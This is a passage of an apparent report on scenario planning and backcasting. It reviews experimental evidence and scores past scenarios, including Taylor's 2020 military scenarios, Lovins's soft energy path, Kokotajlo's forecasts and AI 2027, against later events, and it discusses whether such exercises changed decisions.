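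### What scenarios do to experts' judgement

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock tested scenario thinking by having experts work through scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. They divided broad possibilities into more specific ones and judged how likely each was. Afterwards, many experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, because the scenarios had made too many futures seem likely at once. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers he calls foxes, who normally forecast better than experts committed to one big idea.

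In the AI example, an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance of a halt, then reads three believable stories about how one could come about and gives each 6 percent. If the stories are mutually exclusive, the analyst has implicitly raised the chance of a halt to at least 18 percent without learning any new facts.

These experiments are unusually relevant to the cone of plausibility because they involved experts, political questions and several scenarios. However, they don't reproduce a full workshop, where colleagues can object to a story. A simple safeguard is to define the futures so that exactly one must happen, and make their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

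Other researchers have reported benefits, mostly by measuring something different.

- Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this can correct overconfidence.
- Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, compared scenario planning with conventional planning tools among management students. Scenario planning made their decisions less dependent on how the researchers worded the problem, and improved the quality of the decisions as the study measured it.
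- Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, worked with transport specialists in planning workshops. After reading a scenario, the specialists favoured investments that would be useful in it and became cooler towards those that would not.

Phadnis and colleagues' workshops are the closest to real policy work, because the specialists were judging public investments of a kind they knew. Using several scenarios did not change the specialists' overall confidence in their judgements, though there was tentative evidence that it led them to prefer flexible options. Flexibility is valuable if the future is uncertain, but the effect of a single scenario also shows how easily one story can influence investment decisions.

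Schoemaker's finding is compatible with Tetlock's, since in both cases people took more possibilities seriously after working with scenarios. This helps someone whose range of forecasts for AI progress by 2030 is too narrow, but harms someone whose probabilities were already reasonable. An agency could therefore use scenarios to decide which possibilities to examine, and ask forecasters who haven't read the scenarios to estimate the probability of each possibility.

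### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies teach the cone and backcasting along with other structured analytic techniques, which break analysis into explicit steps. In the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that American agencies were increasingly using these techniques but had made little effort to learn whether they worked.

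The few earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments published in 2000, but had little effect in the other. A 2004 experiment by the research organisation MITRE tested a technique in which analysts look for evidence against each of several explanations. The technique reduced bias towards a preferred explanation only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Other researchers found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view being challenged.

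Artner and colleagues also compared a small sample of intelligence publications. Those that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications, although their reasoning wasn't always clear. The comparison is more realistic than a laboratory study because it used professional analysts' real work. But the techniques weren't assigned at random, so analysts may have chosen them for subjects that already had many possible outcomes.

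Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, both experienced analysts, had already answered Tetlock's criticism. They said that intelligence agencies use scenarios to describe several futures that policymakers may face, not to make predictions. This is a fair defense of the analysts who write the scenarios, but policymakers who divide a budget among those scenarios still have to judge how likely each one is.

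*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini and colleagues, 2018) identifies two weaknesses in the theory behind these techniques. Biases often come in opposing pairs, so a technique that reduces overconfidence can push analysts into underconfidence. Extra steps can also add noise, meaning random differences between judgements that ought to agree. For example, two analysts using the cone may differ slightly at every step and end with very different baselines.

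An agency could easily measure this noise by giving two teams the same question and briefing. If their scenarios differ greatly, readers should know that the result depends on who took part. The exercise would also show whether the method is worth the time it takes, which matters because Artner and colleagues report that many analysts consider structured techniques too slow for urgent work.

### Help from AI

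AI systems can now take part in these exercises. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams listed the benefits and risks of either an AI chatbot companion or a medical AI system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Half the teams could use an assistant running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

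Most teams used a structured method. In a futures wheel, participants write a change in the middle of a page and add rings of consequences around it. In empathy mapping, they describe what one affected person would see, think and feel. The researchers also shortlisted backcasting but did not test it. People working in law or AI engineering then rated every idea.

| Measure | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
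|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and mitigations listed | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Plausibility of mitigations (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.31 | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| Participants' confidence in assessing risks (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Participants' anxiety (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| Comfort in using or recommending the application (1–5) | 2.74 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

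For the chatbot, teams with AI help listed 48 percent more ideas, and raters scored those ideas higher for plausibility and likelihood but generally not for creativity. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report a 22 percent increase, although the counts in their table work out to 41 percent. AI help made little difference to the ratings there, except that raters found the risks more distinctive and the mitigations somewhat more effective.

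The experiment produced several hundred ideas, but the evidence is thin because they came from only ten workshops. The researchers tested three methods on the chatbot and two on the kidney system, each with and without AI, so only one team tried each combination. A single talkative or knowledgeable team could account for much of any difference between combinations. The rise in participants' confidence should also be interpreted cautiously. People who had used AI to look for the chatbot's dangers became more comfortable recommending it, but nothing in the experiment showed that it was any safer.

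Participants preferred to use the AI system to organise ideas and provide expertise. They liked that it could group ideas and find real incidents, but they mostly wanted to think for themselves first. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks it suggested tended to concern technical failures, while people contributed more of the long-term and social risks that matter in a policy scenario. Teams that used it when they were short of time admitted to checking its suggestions less carefully.

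Professionals, researchers and students assessed AI together in mixed groups, so the setting resembles a policy workshop more than most of the laboratory studies do. The task was narrower than a workshop's, since participants acted as developers of one product. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.1, so the weak result for the kidney system may not hold for them.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI assistants help people forecast real events. The researchers gave 991 people forecasting questions and either one of two advanced AI assistants or a weaker model for comparison. Both advanced assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter, even though one had been instructed to be overconfident. The questions had near-term numerical answers, so the result supports using AI to forecast indicators more than it supports using AI to write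 scenarios for 2045.

### Testing the full methods

Dhami, Wicke and Önkal ran the most direct experiment on the cone. Participants described what might happen within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering, and they tended to write a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Their scenarios more often scored high on coherence than on other qualities, such as completeness and plausibility. The scenarios they wrote first also scored better on some criteria than later ones, so a group could ask different members to begin with different scenarios.

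Everyone in that experiment used the cone, so it can't show whether the cone works better than ordinary discussion. The experiments on premortems and backward planning had comparison groups, but their participants did not build an end state, test which steps were necessary or assign them to institutions. Together, these experiments give reasonable grounds to expect that parts of backcasting will lengthen people's lists of causes and change their confidence. They can't establish that a complete backcast leads to better policies, or that a complete cone includes what eventually happens.

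A fair test would give every group the same briefing and the same amount of time, then assign some to the cone or backcasting and others to an open discussion. Because members of a group influence one another, researchers would have to treat each group as a single observation. Reliably detecting a medium-sized effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 64 groups for each method. With six people in each group, comparing two methods would require about 768 participants. If the effect were as large as 0.8 standard deviations, about 312 participants would be enough.

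Researchers would also need results they can score. For the cone, they could use forecasting questions about the next year or two. For backcasting, they could adapt the torpedo experiment by disguising a past technology. They would tell groups the outcome and check whether the groups find the decisions that historians consider essential. People could still reasonably doubt that a good result applies to AI, because it would come from a technology whose history is over.

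## How earlier scenarios compare with later events

Old scenarios can also be tested against events, because some of the years they describe have passed. Charles Taylor wrote about 2005 and 2020, Amory Lovins about 2000 and 2025, and several writers on AI about 2025 and 2026.

### What a fair test looks like

Readers can check whether later events fell within the range that a set of scenarios covered, even though nobody can score a scenario as a forecast. They can also check whether the writers chose the drivers that mattered and whether they missed any large developments.

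If a statement appears in only one of four scenarios, it does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, because another scenario may have covered what happened. A statement that appears in all four is in effect a forecast, and if it is wrong, even planners who prepared for every scenario will be unprepared for what happens.

A wide range is also more likely than a narrow one to contain the actual outcome. For example, a forecast that unemployment will be between 0 and 100 percent is certain to be right. A correct forecast therefore deserves more credit if a simple extrapolation would have been wrong.

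### Taylor's scenarios for 2020

The table compares statements from Taylor's 1993 scenarios with the record.

| Statement about 2020 | Where it appears | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US has merged its armed services | ALPHA, CHARLIE and DELTA | The services stayed separate, and the US added a Space Force in 2019 |
| In the European Community, only France and Britain still have armed forces | CHARLIE | Other members cut their forces but kept them, and Germany had about 180,000 troops |
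| NATO is an empty shell | CHARLIE | NATO had 30 members, up from 16 in 1993 |
| Russia and Ukraine each lead a confederacy of former Soviet republics | All four | All 15 republics were independent, and Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine |
| The US spends 5 to 10 percent of national income on defence | All four, taken as a range | About 3.7 percent |
| Between 9 and 24 countries have nuclear weapons | All four, taken as a range | Nine |
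| The world has about 8 billion people | Shared background | About 7.8 billion |

The services did not merge, but this miss is excusable because BRAVO kept them separate. BRAVO differs from 2020 in other ways, however. In that scenario, Congress has set up an 18-month national service programme for all residents, and the active Army has 800,000 to 900,000 soldiers. The real Army had about 480,000, which falls between ALPHA's maximum of 450,000 and DELTA's minimum of 700,000. The Army sizes were planners' responses to the scenarios, not forecasts, but a planner who wanted to know what a mid-sized Army would need had no scenario to consult.

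The confederacies are a more serious error. Taylor admitted that he had invented the three groupings and said their exact number didn't matter. He reasoned that the republics "must join together" because none could survive alone. Every scenario assumed this, so having several scenarios did not protect planners against the mistake. He did better on the Baltic states. He thought Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were the only former Soviet republics likely to join the European Community by 2020, and they are the only ones that did. In DELTA, the Russian-led confederacy threatens Europe and other former Soviet republics more than it threatens the United States, which fits Russia's later conduct quite well.

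The 1993 edition claims that Taylor had anticipated many of the changes since 1988, such as the Soviet Union's turn inward. The 1988 edition only partly supports this, because Taylor foresaw a decline but expected the Soviet Union to survive it. In its BRAVO scenario, the Soviet Union still exists in 2020 and is a larger threat than in 1990. Its DELTA scenario is called "Muted Bipolar World". For the 1993 edition, Taylor changed "Bipolar" to "Multipolar" and replaced the Soviet Union in BRAVO with the new confederacy.

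His range for defence spending failed completely. The US was already spending less than 5 percent of its national income on defence when he wrote, yet he assumed at least that much even in the isolationist ALPHA. The text of CHARLIE puts the defence budget at its lowest level since the 1930s, but the accompanying table puts it at 7 to 8 percent of national income. These contradict each other, so nobody could score that scenario consistently.

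The actual outcome for nuclear weapons fell within Taylor's range, but only at its lower limit. In the shared background, he saw a better-than-even chance that the number of nuclear-armed countries would approach 24 or more, and he listed candidates including Chile, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. That forecast should count against him in any assessment that credits him for the range.

Taylor's four drivers have a mixed record. He was right to worry about whether industry could increase production quickly. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American and European governments took years to raise artillery shell production. He was largely wrong to expect local communities to turn against military bases. When the US government closed bases in 2005, many towns lobbied to keep theirs because of the jobs.

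He also left out two developments that dominated American military planning. One was the series of wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Taylor gave strikes by sophisticated international terrorists a medium probability, between 0.34 and 0.65, but the US does not have a large army fighting abroad in any of his worlds for 2005. It had roughly 150,000 troops in Iraq that year. The other was the rise of China. Taylor thought no country was likely to challenge America's position for 30 years or more.

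An Army planner in 1993 would have learned something from the scenarios, especially from the warning about industry. But the tracking that was supposed to make the scenarios valid didn't reveal that the belief about the Soviet republics was mistaken.

### Lovins's soft path

Lovins's "soft path" of 1976 was a backcast from an energy system he wanted, so it doesn't fail merely because the United States chose otherwise. But he also drew a curve for total energy use, which readers can compare with actual use.

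The US used about 72 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy in 1975. Most official and industry projections from the mid-1970s put energy use in 2000 between about 120 and 160 quads, while Lovins's soft path reached about 95. Actual use in 2000 was about 99 quads, so Lovins was about 4 percent too low and most of the other projections were roughly 20 to 60 percent too high.

This result is impressive because simple extrapolation would not have predicted it. The economy also more than doubled between 1975 and 2000, although Lovins's critics had doubted that it could grow with so little extra energy. The result supports one step in his pathway, that Americans could get much more value from each unit of energy.

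The energy mix did not follow the soft path, on which small-scale renewable sources would supply about a third of the country's energy by 2000 and nearly all of it by 2025. Renewable sources of every kind, including large dams, supplied about 6 percent in 2000 and about 9 percent in 2024, when fossil fuels still supplied more than 80 percent. Lovins was closer on nuclear power, which he expected to disappoint. US utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors.

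The total doesn't show that his policies worked, either. Most of the country never adopted the neighbourhood heating systems he recommended. Energy use grew slowly partly because of efficiency, as he had argued, but also because oil prices jumped again in 1979 and factories moved abroad. Planners could have used his total to avoid building too many power stations, but they would have been short of fuel if they had also relied on his mix.

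### *What 2026 looks like*

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He objected that most stories are written backwards from an ending chosen in advance. His procedure resembles Taylor's forward tracking but yields one scenario instead of four, so readers can judge how close the story came to events but not whether events fell within a range.

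In *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), a reviewer on the forum LessWrong extracted 35 statements about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year builds on guesses about the year before.

The score is less reliable than it looks, because the reviewer spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group Kokotajlo founded. The statements ranged from easy ones, such as "the hype is building" in 2022, to bold ones, such as the claim that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover their training costs within about a year.

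The reviewer thought the technical statements had held up better than those about society. Kokotajlo largely agreed when Collier (2026) went through the scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that developers would get better results by letting models write notes to themselves and work for longer, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. But he had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories, which he now thinks was probably wrong. Propaganda takes up much of his account of 2024 and 2026, so the scenario failed on one of its main drivers.

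The scenario was right about some outcomes but wrong about how they would come about. In it, developers create capable agents by training language models on games, especially the negotiation board game Diplomacy. In reality, developers trained them mostly on mathematics, programming and web research. An investor could have relied on the scenario to judge whether agents would arrive, but might have bought shares in a games developer if they had used it to choose a company.

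Kokotajlo also underestimated AI in places. In his scenario for 2025, AI systems' ideas for research are mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage". By late 2026, real AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They again wrote the scenario forward in time, one period after another. According to the announcement, *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, they also drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback.

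In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, the team compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. Overall, it found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
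| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date a leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the team combined its results. The team averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and taking their median would have given 84 percent.

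The score for time horizons depends on whether progress is compared with the team's graph or its model, because the team mistakenly published a graph that didn't match the model. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the graph and 104 percent of the pace predicted by a central path from the model.

The team also named figures to watch for the end of 2026, and the evidence on them is now mixed. One was annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised, which is above the scenario's figure.

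Time horizons are behind the scenario. To keep pace with it, AI would need to complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80 percent success rate. METR's figure for public models is 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate, which is an easier standard. Going from 27 to 120 hours takes 2.2 doublings, so even at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, public models are nearly eight months behind. Unreleased models may be closer.

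The most important figure is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the leap to superintelligence in *AI 2027* depends on it. In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February the team judged that reality was well behind the scenario. METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes the scenario look more accurate.

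However, the two numbers measure different things. The scenario's figure compares research with and without AI's help, while METR compared two periods and thought AI probably explained most, but not all, of the difference. Researchers also already had some help from AI in the earlier period. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with a figure somewhat below or above 1.9. It is still much better evidence than was available in February, when the team had to rely on a small trial and a survey of Anthropic's staff.

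### The Plateau scenario

The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau storyline, in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), is a recent test of the opposite expectation. It starts by assuming that developers run out of good training data, agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI gradually, and investors lose interest in ever larger projects.

The storyline got some details of 2026 right. Programming agents became routine for software teams, and AI did best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But its main claim, that progress would have levelled off by late 2026, was wrong, as METR's time horizons were still doubling every few months.

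Mathematics provides the most striking evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. The question, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs on his blog. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

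These proofs refute the levelling off but not the whole explanation behind it. Özcan and colleagues supposed that training against automatic checkers would bring remarkable gains on narrow tasks but generalise poorly to others. Proofs are the kind of work a computer can check, and METR's finding that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement also gives this explanation some support. METR's assessment of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with it, since a company whose progress has doubled in speed has not stalled, at least on well-specified tasks.

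The storyline also gets the relationship between computing power and progress wrong. In it, the largest public models take well over 10²⁷ operations to train by mid-2026, yet improve little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the company's models that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Other companies may have trained larger models, but at Anthropic, better methods produced large gains with less than a tenth of the computing power in the storyline.

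The evidence on investment is less clear. Data centres are still attracting money, and Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. But 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026. Investors could still withdraw, though AI would be improving quickly as they did so.

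### Which branches now look less likely

Events have nearly ruled out the Canadian AI Stall scenario, in which AI barely improves by 2030. METR's time horizon was about an hour at the time of the workshop and is now 27 times as long.

Events have not followed Plateau's timeline, but progress could still slow in 2027 or later. One of its two endings, "Decentralised Mayhem", also remains possible. In it, a company publishes a powerful model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks follows in 2028. These attacks would require capable agents and open models, which could both exist without a pause in 2026. A security agency would therefore lose a useful warning if it discarded the whole storyline because its early years were wrong.

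The Big AI storyline has matched events better so far. It assumes that agents become highly capable but still need human oversight, which describes 2026 reasonably well.

At the fast end, the original dates of *AI 2027* look less likely than they did at publication. To meet them, public models would need to go from handling tasks of about a day to fully automating programming within a few months. In February the AI Futures Project estimated that the leap to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if the pace it had measured continued. That estimate allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. METR's later finding supports moving those dates somewhat earlier, but not necessarily back to 2027.

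### Hindsight and famous scenarios

People who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those told a particular outcome thought it had been more likely, even when that outcome had not happened.

The same bias can make vague predictions look precise. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about "bureaucracies" of AI models, and he and Collier now take the word to mean systems of several AI agents working together. This is a fair reading, but someone in 2021 might have accepted other developments as a match. Reviewers would do better to have the scoring rules written by people who don't know the outcome.

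Kokotajlo anticipated critics who would use hindsight against him and challenged them to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is fair because he took the risk of being specific, but it excludes critics who made a few short, correct forecasts. A better test would compare the accuracy of his statements with that of a simple extrapolation from 2021.

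Selection is a separate problem, because readers will probably remember a writer whose scenario came true and forget the others, even if that writer was only lucky. Suppose 100 people each write a scenario with ten independent claims, and every claim has an even chance of being right. Each writer has a 1.1 percent chance of getting at least nine right. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰, or about 67 percent.

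*What 2026 looks like* is vulnerable to this objection because its accuracy helped make it famous. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, cited that accuracy in *Introducing AI 2027* as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. *AI 2027* is a better test because many people read it before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

*2025 in AI predictions* includes several less famous predictions that failed. One was that a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score then was 37.2 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for a model with access to tools, so the forecaster was right that scores would rise but about a year too early.

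A survey avoids the problem of selecting only successful forecasts afterwards, because the organisers collect everyone's answers in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey from 2025. The participants expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. Their forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. *AI 2027* also overestimated the SWE-bench score and underestimated revenue, though by much less, so its errors were partly those of the wider field.

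Reviewers can also limit their own freedom to reinterpret predictions by stating what evidence would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Scenario writers could take a similar step on the day they publish by listing ten statements, the source that will settle each one, and the answer they would expect if present trends continued.

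## Whether the exercises changed decisions

Many practitioners care more about whether a scenario improved anyone's decisions than about whether it was accurate. But citing a scenario in an official plan doesn't show that it had any effect, because the planners may have done what they already intended. An evaluator has to show that they decided differently because of the scenario, and that the new decision was better.

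### The Army and the Air National Guard

The Army used the original cone from the start. Taylor reports that a group of senior generals, chaired by Lieutenant General Norman Schwarzkopf, oversaw the Army's stationing study for 2020. Schwarzkopf approved the four scenarios and recommended them to the Army's major commands for their own planning. The study's planners then used all four to design their method for stationing the Army.

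The Air National Guard, a reserve force of the US Air Force, also used the scenarios. In June 1992 its staff spent five days reviewing them and suggested changes to fit the world after the Soviet collapse. They then used the scenarios for the Guard's 1993 long-range plan.

The Army and the Guard used the scenarios, but Taylor doesn't name a base that the Army kept, closed or moved because of them, or anything in the Guard's plan that would have been different without them. The Army planned against several futures, but the Chief of Staff's order had already asked for alternative scenarios. Taylor, who wrote the scenarios, treats the number of organisations using them as evidence that they were useful, though it is better evidence that they were popular.

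The Army also couldn't decide on its own which bases to close. From 1991 its proposals for closures went through the Defense Department to an independent commission, which could change them. To credit the scenarios with a closure, an evaluator would have to show that they influenced the Army's proposal and that this influence remained after the commission's review.

### What became of three Dutch backcasts

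Better evidence comes from the Netherlands, where Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, followed up three projects on food and farming. Quist carried out about 30 interviews in 2004 and 2005, at least seven years after the first two projects ended and about five years after the third. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011) published an article from this line of research, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting*.

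| Project | Vision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Novel protein foods, mid-1990s | Protein from non-animal sources replaces a substantial share of meat | A research programme, new products from food companies, and activities by campaign groups |
| Multiple land use, mid-1990s | Farming shares land with nature, recreation and water management | A programme in the Winterswijk region, similar visions elsewhere, and some of the ideas in regional plans |
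| Household nutrition, 1998–2000 | Three visions of how households could eat more sustainably | Very little, because funders rejected the follow-up proposals |

After the first two projects, food companies invested at least several million euros in developing, producing and marketing meat alternatives. The province of Gelderland, a water board and a water company also changed some of their practices.

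It is less clear how much the backcasts contributed. In the land-use case, Quist says the changes generally had several causes. In the food case, the market for vegetarian products was growing, and foreign companies were already investing in meat alternatives. Quist counts the dairy company Campina's successful product as part of the project's follow-up, but he also lists the product's arrival in the market among the outside events that helped.

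The changes were also small compared with the visions. Quist calls them niches, meaning limited areas of activity that might lead to a wider transformation. The Dutch agriculture ministry had stopped actively supporting novel protein foods, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important. A group working back from an AI future in 2035 has only about nine years, and the Dutch niches took most of that time to develop.

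In *The coupling of viewing and doing*, Truffer, Metzner and Hoogma recommend creating niches, protected spaces where people can try out a technology and learn from it, because the effect of foresight on technology has otherwise remained unclear. They see niches as a way to connect long-term visions with near-term action.

### Conditions for a lasting effect

Quist found that several conditions helped a project to have a lasting effect.

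- Senior people in the participating organisations protected the work.
- Someone championed the vision after the project ended.
- Participating organisations contributed money or substantial staff time.
- The most important participants had a strong influence.
- The project concentrated on one vision and paid close attention to follow-up.

Developing several visions made follow-up less likely, as did a strong focus on academic results.

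A case from food policy supports the point about champions. *From hindsight to foresight* (2018), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of a study of four food-policy projects, reports that some people in Eindhoven considered parts of the city's vision too radical. The vision might have been sidelined if its main advocate had not negotiated vigorously for it.

The three cases can't show which of these conditions matter most, because the household project differed from the other two in most of them. It was also part of an international research project, while the other two belonged to a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology.

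Government funding may explain much of the difference. It paid for most of the follow-up, and Quist thinks that without it most of the activities would not have happened, or would have happened only on a very small scale. If so, a government could perhaps have achieved similar results by funding research on meat alternatives without a backcast. Comparing funded projects that included a backcast with funded projects that didn't would settle this.

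The household project shows that letting people shape a vision is not enough. Participants strongly influenced the vision's content in two workshops but contributed little beyond attending. In the other projects, smaller groups had influence at particular stages, and some organisations provided money or researchers. The organiser of an AI workshop should therefore ask, before it ends, who will pay for the next step.

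Quist had worked on the meat alternatives project and run the household one, so he was not an outside evaluator. He also interviewed Vergragt, his thesis supervisor. Quist reported that his own project had led to almost nothing, which makes his account more credible. But Dutch researchers had carried out several dozen backcasts since the early 1990s, so two successes among three chosen cases don't give a success rate. Kishita and colleagues mention only a few attempts to compare backcasting studies systematically.

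### Making the last step a decision

Wilson and colleagues attribute backcasting's weak connection with present policy to its last step, choosing the first actions. Researchers have written a lot about creating visions and pathways, but much less about this step. Robinson had noticed the difficulty in 1982, when he warned that a backcast could be so vague that everything looks feasible, or so rigid that it resembles a five-year plan.

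Wilson and colleagues' remedy uses value-focused thinking, a method developed by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. People state what they want to achieve before they look for options. Wilson and colleagues apply it in four steps to the end of a backcast.

1. *Turn each part of the vision into an objective with a direction.* "Solar panels on every roof" becomes "maximise the number of roofs with solar panels".
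2. *Turn the pathway into intermediate objectives.* These might include more research, more factories and larger tax incentives.
3. *List policies that could be adopted now.* The participants consider only policies within their own authority.
4. *Compare the policies against all the objectives.* A policy that limits urban sprawl, for example, may also limit people's freedom to choose where they live.

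They designed this for a project on the region around Vancouver, in which local and regional policymakers used a computer model to explore the next 40 years. They also recommend including a short-term substitute for each distant goal, because otherwise a policy could score well for being easy to start even if it doesn't help reach the goal.

Suppose a science minister wants the government to be able to test advanced AI models without relying on their developers. The figures in this table are invented.

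| Option | Models tested in 2028 | Annual cost | Expertise left in government by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train existing civil servants | 10 | £4 million | High |
| Hire experienced testers | 15 | £8 million | Medium |
| Pay outside evaluators | 20 | £6 million | Low |

Outside evaluators would test the most models in 2028 but leave the government with little expertise of its own. The last column shows this. The minister still has to decide how many tests to give up for lasting expertise, but can now explain the choice to Parliament and the Treasury.

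The method only partly suits AI policy. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that decision analysts usually work with one decision-maker, a clear problem and a period of less than five years. An international limit on dangerous AI systems would need several governments and companies to act together, and a better comparison of options won't make them agree. In the 2006 paper, Wilson and colleagues argue for the method but don't show that it changes policy. They describe their trial with policymakers in a companion paper.

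### Official use of AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly to inform the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warns that the office may have missed some evidence or perspectives as a result. The scenarios are an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that the UK's technology department, DSIT, produced for the summit and that does not represent government policy. Neither document shows what any delegation did with the scenarios.

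The scenarios may have influenced what people discussed at the summit, but they can't have caused the decision to hold it, because the office wrote them for a summit that was already planned. The office recommended stronger international collaboration and better ways to evaluate AI. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks, and the UK launched an institute to test advanced models. These steps fit the recommendations, but they aren't strong evidence that the scenarios changed policy, because the government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and the summit itself in June.

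In its 2026 report, the Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the first scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". It names the Department of Health and Social Care as one user. The demand suggests that officials find the scenarios helpful, but the office is reporting on its own work. Showing an effect on health policy would require an example of a plan, such as one for buying medical AI, that the department changed after testing it against the scenarios.

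The Privy Council Office's part in the Ottawa workshop shows official interest in the subject, but it doesn't show that the Canadian government accepted any of the recommendations. Canada appointed its first minister for AI in May 2025, about seven weeks after the workshop, but this timing is also weak evidence. The prime minister was forming a new cabinet after an election and could have created the post for many other reasons.

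### Why effects are hard to prove

The Government Office for Science acknowledges in its toolkit that it is hard to prove the impact of futures work afterwards. It expects benefits such as finding new ideas, resolving hidden assumptions and avoiding bad ideas. A bad idea that officials drop early may leave no trace in the final policy.

Influence can also be slow and indirect. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), a study of energy scenarios, finds that explorative scenarios rarely affect investment directly, but their ideas eventually enter the forecasts that governments and investors use if they become convincing enough. An evaluator may therefore miss the effect after two years, and will struggle to separate it from other causes after twenty.

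Influence may also make decisions worse. The same study suggests that the *World Energy Outlook*, an influential annual report, could have encouraged more investment in solar power if its cautious projections for solar had been higher.

According to the toolkit, impact comes from involving decision-makers throughout the process, not just sending them a final report. This fits Quist's finding about support from senior people. But officials who agree to spend several days on the future of AI may already be more inclined to act than their colleagues, so if they later do more, the workshop may not be the reason.

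### An evaluation that could show an effect

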